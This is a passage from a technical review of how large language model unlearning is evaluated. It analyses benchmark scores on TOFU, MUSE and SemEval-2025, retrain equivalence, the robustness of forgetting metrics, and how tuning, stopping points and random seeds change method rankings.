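| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

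(SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. AltPO trains the model towards plausible invented answers, and the two "Idk" methods train it to say that it doesn't know.)

Gradient difference comes last when privacy counts:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97} + \frac{1}{0.003} + \frac{1}{0.79}} = \frac{3}{1.03 + 333.3 + 1.27} \approx 0.009$$

Without privacy, it comes first:

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.97} + \frac{1}{0.79}} = \frac{2}{1.03 + 1.27} \approx 0.87$$

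Both results describe the same trained model. In the three-part score, the privacy term supplies over 99% of the denominator, so the other two scores have little effect on the result. An ordinary average of the three scores would put gradient difference second, at 0.59, behind SimNPO at 0.65. So even researchers who agree that privacy should count could rank gradient difference second or last, depending on which average they use.

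The privacy score of 0.003 is also lower than the original model's 0.10, so by this measure gradient difference made the model less like a retrained one. AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO also lowered the score, but by less.

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorisation and utility alone. Privacy scores require a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. Choosing settings without privacy scores favoured runs with aggressive forgetting, and a gentler run of gradient difference might have scored better on privacy. If its other two scores had stayed the same, gradient difference would have come first overall with a privacy score of only about 0.3.

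### When the ideal model loses

The retrained model never saw the forget set, but it gets 0.47 on the two-part score, below six of the eight methods. Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for it in both rankings, but that figure seems to have been carried over from the three-part score. Even at 0.58, it would rank below four methods.

The retrained model ranks lower because its memorisation score is only 0.31. It has no information about the invented authors, but it can still predict the sentence templates, the common words and the names that appear in the questions. To score much higher, a model has to predict the answers less accurately than a model that was never trained on them.

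Gradient difference did much worse. Its score of 0.97 is a harmonic mean of four numbers, so each must be at least about 0.87. The model therefore ranked the correct next token first for at most about one token in eight, even counting words like "the". Its Truth Ratio was at most 0.13, whereas a model with no knowledge should score around 0.5. It must have given false answers much higher probability than true ones, and this kind of odd behaviour exposes a forget set.

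So the two-part score doesn't measure closeness to the ideal, and it's a doubtful measure of maximum removal because it rewards a model for mispredicting words that contain no unwanted knowledge. One repair is to divide each memorisation score by the retrained model's 0.31 and cap the result at 1, so that exceeding the retrained model's score adds nothing. SimNPO and NPO then both score about 1.00, AltPO and IdkDPO 0.97, and gradient difference 0.88. Even with privacy still left out, gradient difference drops from first to fifth, because it had ranked first by overshooting the retrained model's score.

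### Over- and under-unlearning in MUSE

Lee and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, each alone and with a retain loss or a KL penalty. The table gives each method's PrivLeak score on News (zero is ideal) and its score for retained knowledge. The AUC column is calculated from PrivLeak and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47. An AUC near 0 means the forget articles are too familiar to the model, and an AUC near 1 means they are too unfamiliar.

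| Model or method | PrivLeak | AUC | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 0% | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 108.1% | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| GA+KL | −96.1% | 0.02 | 44.8 |
| NPO alone | 24.4% | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 105.8% | 0.97 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | −95.8% | 0.02 | 45.4 |

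The choice between gradient ascent and NPO made almost no difference to privacy once either was combined with a retain loss or a KL penalty. With a retain loss, both methods over-unlearned by about the same amount, and an attacker could pick out the forget articles almost perfectly by their unusually high losses. With a KL penalty, both stayed close to the original model, and the attacker could pick out the articles almost perfectly by their unusually low losses.

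Plain gradient ascent came closest to the privacy target, missing the acceptable range by 0.2 points, but the resulting model had lost all the knowledge it was meant to retain. This makes sense if the collapsed model predicts every article equally badly, because the forget articles then don't stand out. In their text, Lee and colleagues describe plain ascent as over-unlearning with an AUC above 0.7, which doesn't fit the 5.2% score they report.

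A retain loss may therefore make privacy worse. Training on other BBC articles helps the model recover its ability to predict news in general, while ascent keeps the loss on the forget articles high. The attacker detects the gap between the loss on the forget articles and the loss on other news.

The KL results depend partly on when training stopped. Lee and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch in which retained knowledge fell below the retrained model's level. On News, the original model was only 0.2 points above that level, so almost any damage would have ended the run. Longer training with the KL penalty might have brought PrivLeak closer to zero while removing more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

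On Books, all six methods count as under-unlearning. Gradient ascent scored −25.0%, gradient difference −26.5% and GA+KL −40.2%, compared with −57.5% for the original model. The scores for gradient ascent and gradient difference are surprising, because those models could no longer reproduce any of the novels' text. The retrained model used as the reference may explain them. Lee and colleagues note that the forget and holdout sets can differ in ways unrelated to training, which moves the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5. If a collapsed model has an AUC of 0.5, a score of −25% implies that the retrained model's AUC was about 0.67. NPO without regularisation also collapsed and scored −24.3%, so any collapsed model may score near −25% on Books.

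### SemEval's minimum score

In 2025, the language-processing competition series SemEval ran a contest on unlearning, organised by the group behind LUME and using that benchmark. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe how they combined both goals in one total. Each entry received three scores:

- The task score is the harmonic mean of 12 results, which cover text completion and question answering on the forget and retain sets of three tasks. Forget results count as one minus their value.
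- The privacy score is $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, where AUC measures how well an attacker can identify the forgotten biographies. A retrained model would have required repeating the pretraining, so the organisers used chance level as the target.
- The utility score is accuracy on MMLU.

The total is the ordinary average of the three. SemEval's *Unlearning sensitive content from Large Language Models*, the contest's website, gives these results for the baselines on the 7-billion-parameter model:

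| Method | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| GA+KL | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

Gradient ascent and GA+KL have the highest totals, although both models collapsed. Their task scores are zero because they could no longer answer anything about the retain set, and their MMLU accuracy is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Most of their total comes from the privacy score, which is very high for a model that predicts everything equally badly.

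A model that guessed at random would get 0 for the tasks, 1 for privacy and 0.25 for MMLU, an average of 0.417. Both that score and gradient ascent's 0.394 would have beaten the fourth-placed team, which scored 0.376. The original model would have scored about 0.165, all of it from its MMLU accuracy of 0.494, so NPO's 0.188 was only a little better than no unlearning.

Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore excluded any 7B entry with an MMLU accuracy below 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's. They give gradient ascent as an example of the trivial solutions they wanted to exclude. The website lists only gradient ascent and GA+KL as discarded, but gradient difference, at 0.348, also falls below the threshold.

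The minimum MMLU accuracy also decided who won the contest. A team called SHA256 used a reweighted form of gradient difference on the model's first five layers and scored 0.711, slightly more than the eventual winner's 0.706. But the organisers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275. A harmonic mean of the three scores would have put the winner ahead without a threshold, with 0.65 against SHA256's 0.52.

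The winning team, AILS-NTUA, also built on gradient difference. It unlearned the forget set in chunks, mixed each chunk with a larger amount of retain data, and trained only small added matrices. It scored 0.827 on the tasks, 0.847 on privacy and 0.443 on MMLU, so a careful version of this baseline can do fairly well on both goals at once. However, the model reportedly produced garbage tokens on some prompts.

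As in OpenUnlearning, the privacy term decided first place. The runner-up, ZJUKLAB, had better task and MMLU scores than the winner but scored only 0.048 for privacy. Without the privacy term, ZJUKLAB would have won 0.71 to 0.64.

### The order of training

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods like plain gradient ascent cannot, in general, match a retrained model, which has so far served as a fixed, reachable target. The obstacle is that developers train models in stages, and training on the same data in a different order produces a different model.

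Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. One model trains on data set A and then on B, with a penalty at each stage for moving away from the previous solution. Another trains on B and then A. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on $k$ forget examples, whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $X$ and whose correct outputs form a vector $y$. With squared loss and step size $\eta$, each step is

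$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top (X\theta - y)$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y$, so the difference $\Delta$ between their parameters follows

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

Any part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs therefore grows by at least a constant factor at every step. For example, with one forget input of length 1 and a step size of 0.05, the factor is 1.1. If the two models' predictions for that input start 0.01 apart, they are about 1.2 apart after 50 steps and about 138 apart after 100.

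Yu and colleagues show that, for data from continuous distributions, the initial difference along the forget inputs is almost never zero. After enough steps, the average squared gap between the two models' predictions on $m$ test points is at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \|P\Delta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1 + \rho)^{2t}$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference along the forget inputs, $\sigma$ measures how strongly the test inputs overlap with them, and $\rho$ is a positive growth rate. If both models were within an average squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they could be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart. Once the gap exceeds this, at least one of them must have missed the target. When A is the forget set, deleting it leaves only B in either order, so the two models do share a target.

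The exponential growth depends on the squared loss, whose gradient increases with the error. In a language model, the gradient with respect to a token's logit can't exceed 1 in size, so a gap eventually stops growing, but it can still become large. In the simple one-logit model of gradient ascent, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.99 needs about 80 steps of size 1 to fall to 0.95. If the answer starts at 0.95 in a second model, the first model stays about 80 steps behind.

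To test language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models in four stages, covering instruction following, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made the refusals the forget set and placed that stage first, second, third or last, keeping the other three in the same order. Without the refusals, the training sequence is therefore identical in all four cases. They then unlearned for one epoch. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals, including 20 rephrasings.

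| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

(The two largest models used half the learning rate of the others.)

On the smallest Llama model, the same algorithm on the same data lowered the log-probability 44 times as much when the refusals came first as when they came last. The order also altered side effects, and on the two largest models the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Results for NPO and SimNPO also depended on the order, as did results at other learning rates.

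Forgetting was slowest when unlearning came straight after the model had learned the data. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect and report one exception among their 15 combinations of model and method, although their results include two, both with SimNPO. The effect may matter for TOFU and MUSE, where unlearning directly follows fine-tuning on the forget set. A setting that works there could be too aggressive for data that a model learned much earlier. However, these benchmarks train on the forget and retain sets together, so they aren't fully comparable to training in separate stages.

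Training order also affected whether forgetting extended to other phrasings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two phrasings of an unsafe answer and a refusal, in all six orders, then applied gradient ascent to one phrasing. The other phrasing became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted phrasing first. In the other four, gradient ascent suppressed the targeted phrasing but not its equivalent. The result of aiming for maximum removal therefore also depends on training history.

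These experiments compare unlearned models with one another rather than with a retrained model, so they don't show how far any of them was from the target. A developer could also stop each run at a different step to compensate for its history, but would need to know that history or have a retrained model for comparison.

The result covers only "local" methods, which use gradients from the forget set alone. Of the three baselines, only plain gradient ascent is local. Gradient difference and GA+KL also use retain data, which could pull models with different training histories towards the same predictions on that data. But neither has a target for the forget set, so they may not match the retrained model even though the theorem doesn't apply to them. Yu and colleagues also expect the amount of retain data needed to grow with the complexity of the data.

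### Same outputs, different models

A method that matched the retrained model's outputs might still not satisfy someone worried about hazardous knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this by training a model to copy those outputs directly, which unlearning methods normally can't do because they don't have them. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until the KL divergence between their predictions was close to zero.

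The two models now behaved almost identically, but when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had learned to imitate the same English-only model showed no such advantage. Training the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs had hidden its Korean ability without removing it from the parameters. The same happened with arithmetic when the forget set was multiplication and division.

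This suggests a remedy that also works with the baselines, which is to train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. Lee, Foote and colleagues did this with a model unlearned by gradient difference. The fresh network learned the wanted behaviour but relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did. Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so they also tried starting from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At the strongest setting, this was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much compute.

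## Do the scores detect what a model still knows?

After the bilingual model was trained to copy an English-only one, it retained Korean that a score based on its predictions couldn't have detected. The usual forgetting scores have the same weakness because they measure the text a model generates or the probability it assigns to an answer. Gradient ascent can also damage a model so badly that it can't answer anything, which gives it an excellent forgetting score whether or not the knowledge is still in its parameters.

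### Scores before and after stress tests

Before choosing extraction strength for their calibrated comparison, Wang and colleagues tested it against ROUGE, perplexity, KL divergence from the original model, and exact memorisation (the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first). They reasoned that a score that tracks knowledge should rank models in roughly the same order before and after an intervention that changes their behaviour but not their knowledge.

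Their models covered Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, all three TOFU forget sets and four methods: plain gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, and training the model to say that it doesn't know. They scored each model before and after four interventions:

- Jailbreaking: the prompt pressures the model to answer.
- Probing: a small added layer tries to read the answers from the model's intermediate activations.
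- Relearning: the model trains briefly on the forget set again.
- Token noise: random tokens replace 5% of the text used for scoring.

They then calculated the correlation between the scores before and after relearning. Suppose three models have extraction strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If relearning raises these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the correlation is 1. If it changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is −0.5, because the model that seemed to have forgotten the most now has the highest extraction strength.

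Relearning changed the scores most. ROUGE was the least robust to it and extraction strength the most robust. Extraction strength was also the most robust to probing, where perplexity on retained data correlated negatively with its values before probing. Jailbreaking and token noise had less effect, and perplexity, exact memorisation and extraction strength were similarly robust to them.

A high correlation shows that a score is consistent, not that it is correct. In the first example, the score passes perfectly even though every model regains 0.2, which a developer would want to know. The interventions may also have added knowledge, because relearning supplies the answers again and Wang and colleagues trained the probe on all of TOFU, including the forget set. They consider jailbreaking and probing the more appropriate tests, but extraction strength had no clear lead under jailbreaking.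 The collapsed gradient ascent models had extraction strength close to zero, and any that stayed there after an intervention would have raised the correlation.

### Models known to have or lack the facts

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, half with the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and half without them, so they already knew which models had been taught the facts. The first half trained on the original questions and answers, on the same questions with paraphrased answers, or on biographies containing the facts. The other half trained on the retain set alone, on the forget questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of celebrities. They used five learning rates and two stopping points for each kind of data.

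A score's *faithfulness* is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen one without them. Extraction strength has a faithfulness of 0.92, so it ranks about 70 of the 900 pairs of models in the wrong order. ROUGE, at 0.79, misranks about 190. ROUGE probably does worse because a model trained on wrong answers still reproduces most of the sentence template.

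The *robustness* test applied two kinds of change to about 400 models unlearned by eight methods. One was quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. If unlearning changed a parameter only slightly, it can round to the same value as the original model's parameter. Quantisation adds no information about the forget set, so if a score rises afterwards, the earlier score probably missed knowledge the model still had.

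The other change was brief training on the forget set. Any model learns from that, so they compared the result with the same training on a retrained model:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}}\right)$$

If both models start with an extraction strength of 0.10, and the retrained one rises to 0.30 while the unlearned one rises to 0.60, $R$ is 0.4. Their starting scores are equal even though the unlearned model still has some knowledge that the retrained one lacks.

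The table shows eight of the twelve scores that Dorna and colleagues tested. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the quantisation and relearning results, and the overall figure is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

| Score | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
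| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%++) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranked first, as it had for Wang and colleagues. The Truth Ratio, in the version where a high value means the model has the knowledge, best separated the two groups of models but did poorly after relearning. Most of the membership inference tests were almost as faithful but much more fragile. MUSE's PrivLeak uses one of these tests, Min-K%, so compressing a model can be enough to change its privacy verdict.

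Both tests are necessary because a score that gave every model the same number would be perfectly robust but useless for detecting knowledge. The probability of a paraphrased answer barely changed with relearning, but it was the worst of the twelve scores at distinguishing models that had the facts from those that didn't.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* later tested 20 scores in the same way and found the same weak points but different numbers. The Truth Ratio was again among the most faithful scores, ranking second, but its relearning result was only 0.23. The ROUGE variants got between 0.06 and 0.20, far below the 0.48 in the table, so these figures depend a good deal on which models the test uses. The paper's own score did best, at 0.95 overall. It examines a model's internal activations instead of its answers, so an outside auditor without access to the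 parameters couldn't use it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same two tests to scores for models that take images as well as text.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some stress tests add so much new information to a model that they reteach it the material, which makes unlearning look worse than it was. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible. Dividing by the retrained model's gain, as Dorna and colleagues do, corrects for much of this effect, but Wang and colleagues' correlation doesn't.

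### Models outside the tested range

Both evaluations use TOFU, and Dorna and colleagues used a single forget set and a single 1-billion-parameter model, so their 60 models are closely related. They say the findings need extending to other settings. A score that works on 20 questions about each invented author might be worse at detecting knowledge that a larger model learned from thousands of scattered documents.

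A more specific problem with gradient difference is that the faithfulness test compares models that learned the facts with models that never did, and an over-unlearned model belongs to neither group. In Dorna and colleagues' ranking of methods, the gradient difference model's Truth Ratio was so low that a threshold chosen on the 60 models would place it firmly among those that lack the facts. But, like a model that scores below chance on WMDP, it probably still has some information about which answers are true. So the Truth Ratio, which was the best score at sorting ordinary models, could be seriously misleading here.

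The robustness test also left out any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. This is reasonable, because nobody would want to use such a model, but it removes the collapsed runs, which are mainly what the dispute about the baselines concerns. Of the three baselines, the test included only gradient difference. Wang and colleagues included gradient difference and plain gradient ascent, but not GA+KL.

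### Small changes to the questions

Even a reliable score only measures performance on the questions in the benchmark. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their models with one set of questions about the forgotten material and a separate set about everything else. They then made small changes to the questions, without trying to trick the model.

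One test on TOFU combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. For instance, a prompt asks for the names of an author born in Astana in 1952, who is in the forget set, and an author born in Accra in 1953, who isn't. A retrained model named the second author correctly but not the first. A model trained to refuse questions about the forget set refused the whole prompt. A method called ECO trains a classifier to detect forget questions and corrupts the prompts it flags, but the classifier missed this prompt and the model named both authors. Over the 10% forget set, both refusal training and ECO did much worse on retained questions when they were paired with forget questions.

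Plain gradient ascent scored about the same on retained questions either way, though lower than the other two methods did on retained questions alone. This may be because ascent makes the model worse at answering in general, while the other two methods train it to recognise a type of question. The result does favour gradient ascent, but the evidence is limited. Thaker and colleagues trained for a single epoch, during which TOFU's learning rate is still warming up, so the run was much gentler than the ones that collapse. They also scored only the retained half of each answer, which doesn't measure how much the model had forgotten.

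They found a similar effect on WMDP. In multiple-choice questions from the retain set, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in the forget data. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy over all subjects fell by 28%, although the ordinary test had shown almost no damage. They didn't try this on any ascent method.

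A system can also do well on TOFU without removing any knowledge from the model. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. The filter blocked every question in the 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% of those in the 10% set, missing one that gave only a surname. It never blocked a retained question.

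ECO's classifier for WMDP also relied on a shortcut. The testing software introduces each question with its subject, and the retained subjects tend to have "college" in their names. Without that introduction, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing.

### Text related to the forget set

Someone who wants a model to unlearn a novel may also expect it to get worse at writing about the novel's characters. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgetting scores are similar for the forget set and closely related text. In their first experiment, they used NPO to unlearn a fantasy novel, then used Min-K% to score sentences from fan fiction based on it. The less a sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared.

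To generate related text automatically, they then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and used it to rephrase sentences repeatedly, pushing each one away from the forget set in the model's representation. They kept a sentence only if it was fluent and if fine-tuning on the forget set had made it clearly more likely, which they took as evidence that the model could learn it from the forget set. Each test used 100 such sentences.

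Jia and colleagues did this for three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, with seven scores each, which makes 126 comparisons. In 77 of them, or 61%, the average scores on the two kinds of text differed by more than half a standard deviation, which they count as inconsistent. None of the seven scores was consistent in every comparison.

The headline figure mixes two opposite results, however. In 68 cases the related text looked less forgotten than the forget set, as they had expected. In the other nine it looked *more* forgotten. The type of text mattered as well:

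| Forget set | Inconsistent comparisons (of 42) | Related text looked less forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 38 |
| Toxic comments | 17 | 15 |
| Biosecurity texts | 22 | 15 |

The evidence is strong for the novel and fairly mixed for the other two. Jia and colleagues also searched for sentences on which the scores would disagree. This is a fair way to show that a score can fail, but the 61% doesn't estimate how often it fails on ordinary related text.

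A bigger limitation is the lack of a model retrained without the novel. A language model wrote the related sentences, so they may be easier to predict than a novelist's prose, and a model that had never seen the novel might show some of the same difference. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from surviving knowledge.

This study did not include any of the three baselines. There is little reason to expect them to generalise better than NPO, because Yu and colleagues found that gradient ascent suppressed one phrasing of an answer but left an equivalent one intact.

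### Ascent against other families of methods

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between an ascent baseline and newer methods. They used 12 methods to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning the retain weight between 1 and 5, and sorted the methods into three families. The first, which includes gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's. The second, which includes RMU, scrambles internal representations. The third trains the model to refuse.

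In their example of a misleading score, the NPO and RMU models chose the same wrong option, D, on a multiple-choice question, so the benchmark counted both as having forgotten. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an irrelevant phrase. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options to nearly the same level, far below those of various junk tokens. The multiple-choice test compares only the four options, so it can't distinguish a model that no longer knows the answer from one that no longer produces sentences on the subject.

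Fan and colleagues therefore also had the models write answers freely, and added tests of following instructions and solving maths problems. On these, NPO did much worse than RMU. Fan and colleagues describe the two as similar on multiple-choice tests of general ability, which is true of their average over three tests. But on MMLU alone NPO scored 0.46 and RMU 0.60, so the multiple-choice format hid only some of the damage. The family of methods that includes gradient difference came last on forgetting and general ability taken together.

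The order changed when they tried to bring the knowledge back:

| Test after unlearning | Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO compared with the other families |
|---|---|
| Further training on the forget data | Generally recovered less |
| Prompts designed to extract the knowledge | Generally recovered less than the RMU family |
| Further training on unrelated tasks | Could recover more, as NPO did compared with RMU |
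| Quantisation | Almost no change on WMDP |

The first two results might suggest that ascent-based methods remove more knowledge. Fan and colleagues instead explain the second by suggesting that these models may be too damaged to write out what they know. Such damage could also explain some of the resistance to retraining, though training on the forget data might also repair some of the damage.

Recovery after unrelated training is stronger evidence that a model kept the knowledge. Training on maths problems or film reviews teaches a model nothing about biosecurity, so if its accuracy on WMDP then rises, most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the parameters already, despite the earlier low score. This test also comes close to what Feng and colleagues ask for, because the training adds almost no information about the forgotten subject.

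Stability under quantisation doesn't carry over to other tasks. On MUSE-Books, NPO's score for knowledge of the novels rose from 2.1, which looks like nearly complete forgetting, to 30.3 after the strongest quantisation. RMU's score appeared to improve, falling from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score for retained knowledge also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the quantised model had lost knowledge in general.

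Of the three baselines, Fan and colleagues tested only gradient difference. Most of their conclusions are about its whole family of five methods, which also includes NPO, SimNPO and two modified versions of NPO. There are no comparable results for plain gradient ascent. GA+KL is missing from this study and from both evaluations of the scores, so its low extraction strength in the calibrated comparison has not been checked in this way.

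## How much do tuning, stopping points and random seeds change the ranking?

Even with a reliable score, a ranking is unfair if it compares the best of twenty runs of one method with a single run of another. Results also depend on how researchers weight the loss terms, when they stop training and which random seeds they use. Most papers report a single run for each method, so readers can't tell how much of one method's lead over another comes from these choices.

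### Unequal tuning budgets

Dorna and colleagues set out to treat all methods alike and report 27 tuning trials for each, but the grid they list for gradient difference has only 20 settings. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues swept gradient difference over several settings but ran plain gradient ascent at only one. Plain ascent has no retain weight to tune, but its learning rate and number of steps matter a great deal, so their result for plain ascent describes only the setting they ran.

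A larger search raises the reported score even when it finds no better setting. Suppose a method has 20 equally good settings, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 scores will be about 0.09 above the settings' true level on average, while the score of a method run only once has no such upward bias. Settings usually differ in quality too, so the larger search also tends to find a better one, which puts the method run once at a further disadvantage.

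Giving every method the same number of trials doesn't equalise the compute. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports that training and scoring one model on MUSE-News took about 25 minutes for gradient ascent, 44 for gradient difference and 85 for NPO. Twenty trials of NPO would therefore take as long as about 39 of gradient difference or 67 of gradient ascent.

Giving every method the same number of trials also means that some methods' settings are searched more finely than others'. In one of their tests, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine runs. That was enough to test nine learning rates for gradient ascent, but only three learning rates at each of three retain weights for gradient difference. If the best retain weight lay between two of those three, the search would have missed it.

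### Weights for one data set at a time

The right balance between ascent and retention differs so much between tasks that a grid built for one task can miss the useful range on another. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* weights the ascent term of gradient difference by 0.01 on MUSE-Books and 1 on MUSE-News, so its tuning covered at least a hundredfold range. For NPO, it keeps both weights at 1 and tunes only $\beta$, which leaves the balance untuned.

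NPO still had the higher overall score in all four comparisons, although its lead ranged from only 0.002 to 0.077:

| Task | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU 10%, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.742 |
| TOFU 10%, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| MUSE-Books | 0.411 | 0.432 |
| MUSE-News | 0.476 | 0.526 |

On MUSE-Books, the weight of 0.01 probably caused too little forgetting, since the model could still reproduce a good deal of the novels. *UnlearningSoup* also tuned gradient difference on this task. Its model scored zero for remembering the novels, but its retained score fell from 67 to 29. Both searches aimed for a good balance, but they missed it in opposite directions. The two studies used different starting models, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

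### When to stop

A gradient ascent run can pass through under-unlearning, a brief good period and collapse, so its result depends on which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the researcher reports. Invented numbers for a single run show how much this matters:

| Epoch | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the highest forget quality reports successful forgetting with a moderate loss of utility. One who always trains for six epochs reports a collapse, and one who requires a utility of at least 0.5 reports little forgetting.

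In the NPO paper, Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the point in training where its forget quality is highest. They therefore choose the model by the same score they report, which has the same effect as picking the best of many trials. Choosing this way also requires a model retrained without the forget data, and a developer who had one could deploy it instead.

The bias helps some methods more than others. It helps most when a score rises to a short peak, as gradient ascent's did on TOFU's 1% set, because a developer without a retrained model would probably stop too early or too late. A badly timed stop matters less for a method that changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues' choice of checkpoint therefore makes gradient ascent look better at forgetting. This makes its failure on the larger sets more convincing, since even its best score there was below the 0.05 threshold. The choice is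 a weaker basis for judging utility, because an earlier checkpoint might have preserved much more of it.

The training loss doesn't indicate when to stop. In *UnlearningSoup*'s analysis of runs on TOFU, the loss changed steadily in one direction while the trade-off between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. Jang and colleagues stop training when memorisation falls to the level measured on unseen text, which is more practical because it needs no retrained model. But this rule only tests whether the model has forgotten enough, and the model may already be damaged by then.

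Some studies, such as *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs*, avoid the collapse by giving gradient ascent a shorter run. A single run can still miss in either direction, as Tiwary and colleagues' results for plain ascent on Llama-3.1-8B show. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| TOFU forget set | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.28 |

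Gradient ascent had the best retention of the eleven methods on the 5% set, but only because it had forgotten almost nothing, and the third worst on the 10% set. Neither result shows how well it could do if it were stopped at the right time.

The stopping point also affects newer methods. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* extended two of its TOFU runs on Llama-3.2-3B from 10 to 15 epochs. SimNPO's overall score rose from 0.688 to 0.734 and NPO's from 0.648 to 0.654, which doubled SimNPO's lead from 0.04 to 0.08.

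### Different seeds, different outcomes

A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. An unlearning experiment has a training seed, which affects how the original model learns the data, and an unlearning seed, which affects the later attempt to remove it. Researchers often repeat the unlearning several times from the same original model.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the training seed in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five seeds, then used the methods in OpenUnlearning to unlearn the 1% forget set once from each model. Gradient ascent was among the methods with the widest spread. Its five runs covered "nearly the full range of possible outcomes" on both model utility and forget quality, so a researcher using a single seed could have reported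 almost any result for this baseline.

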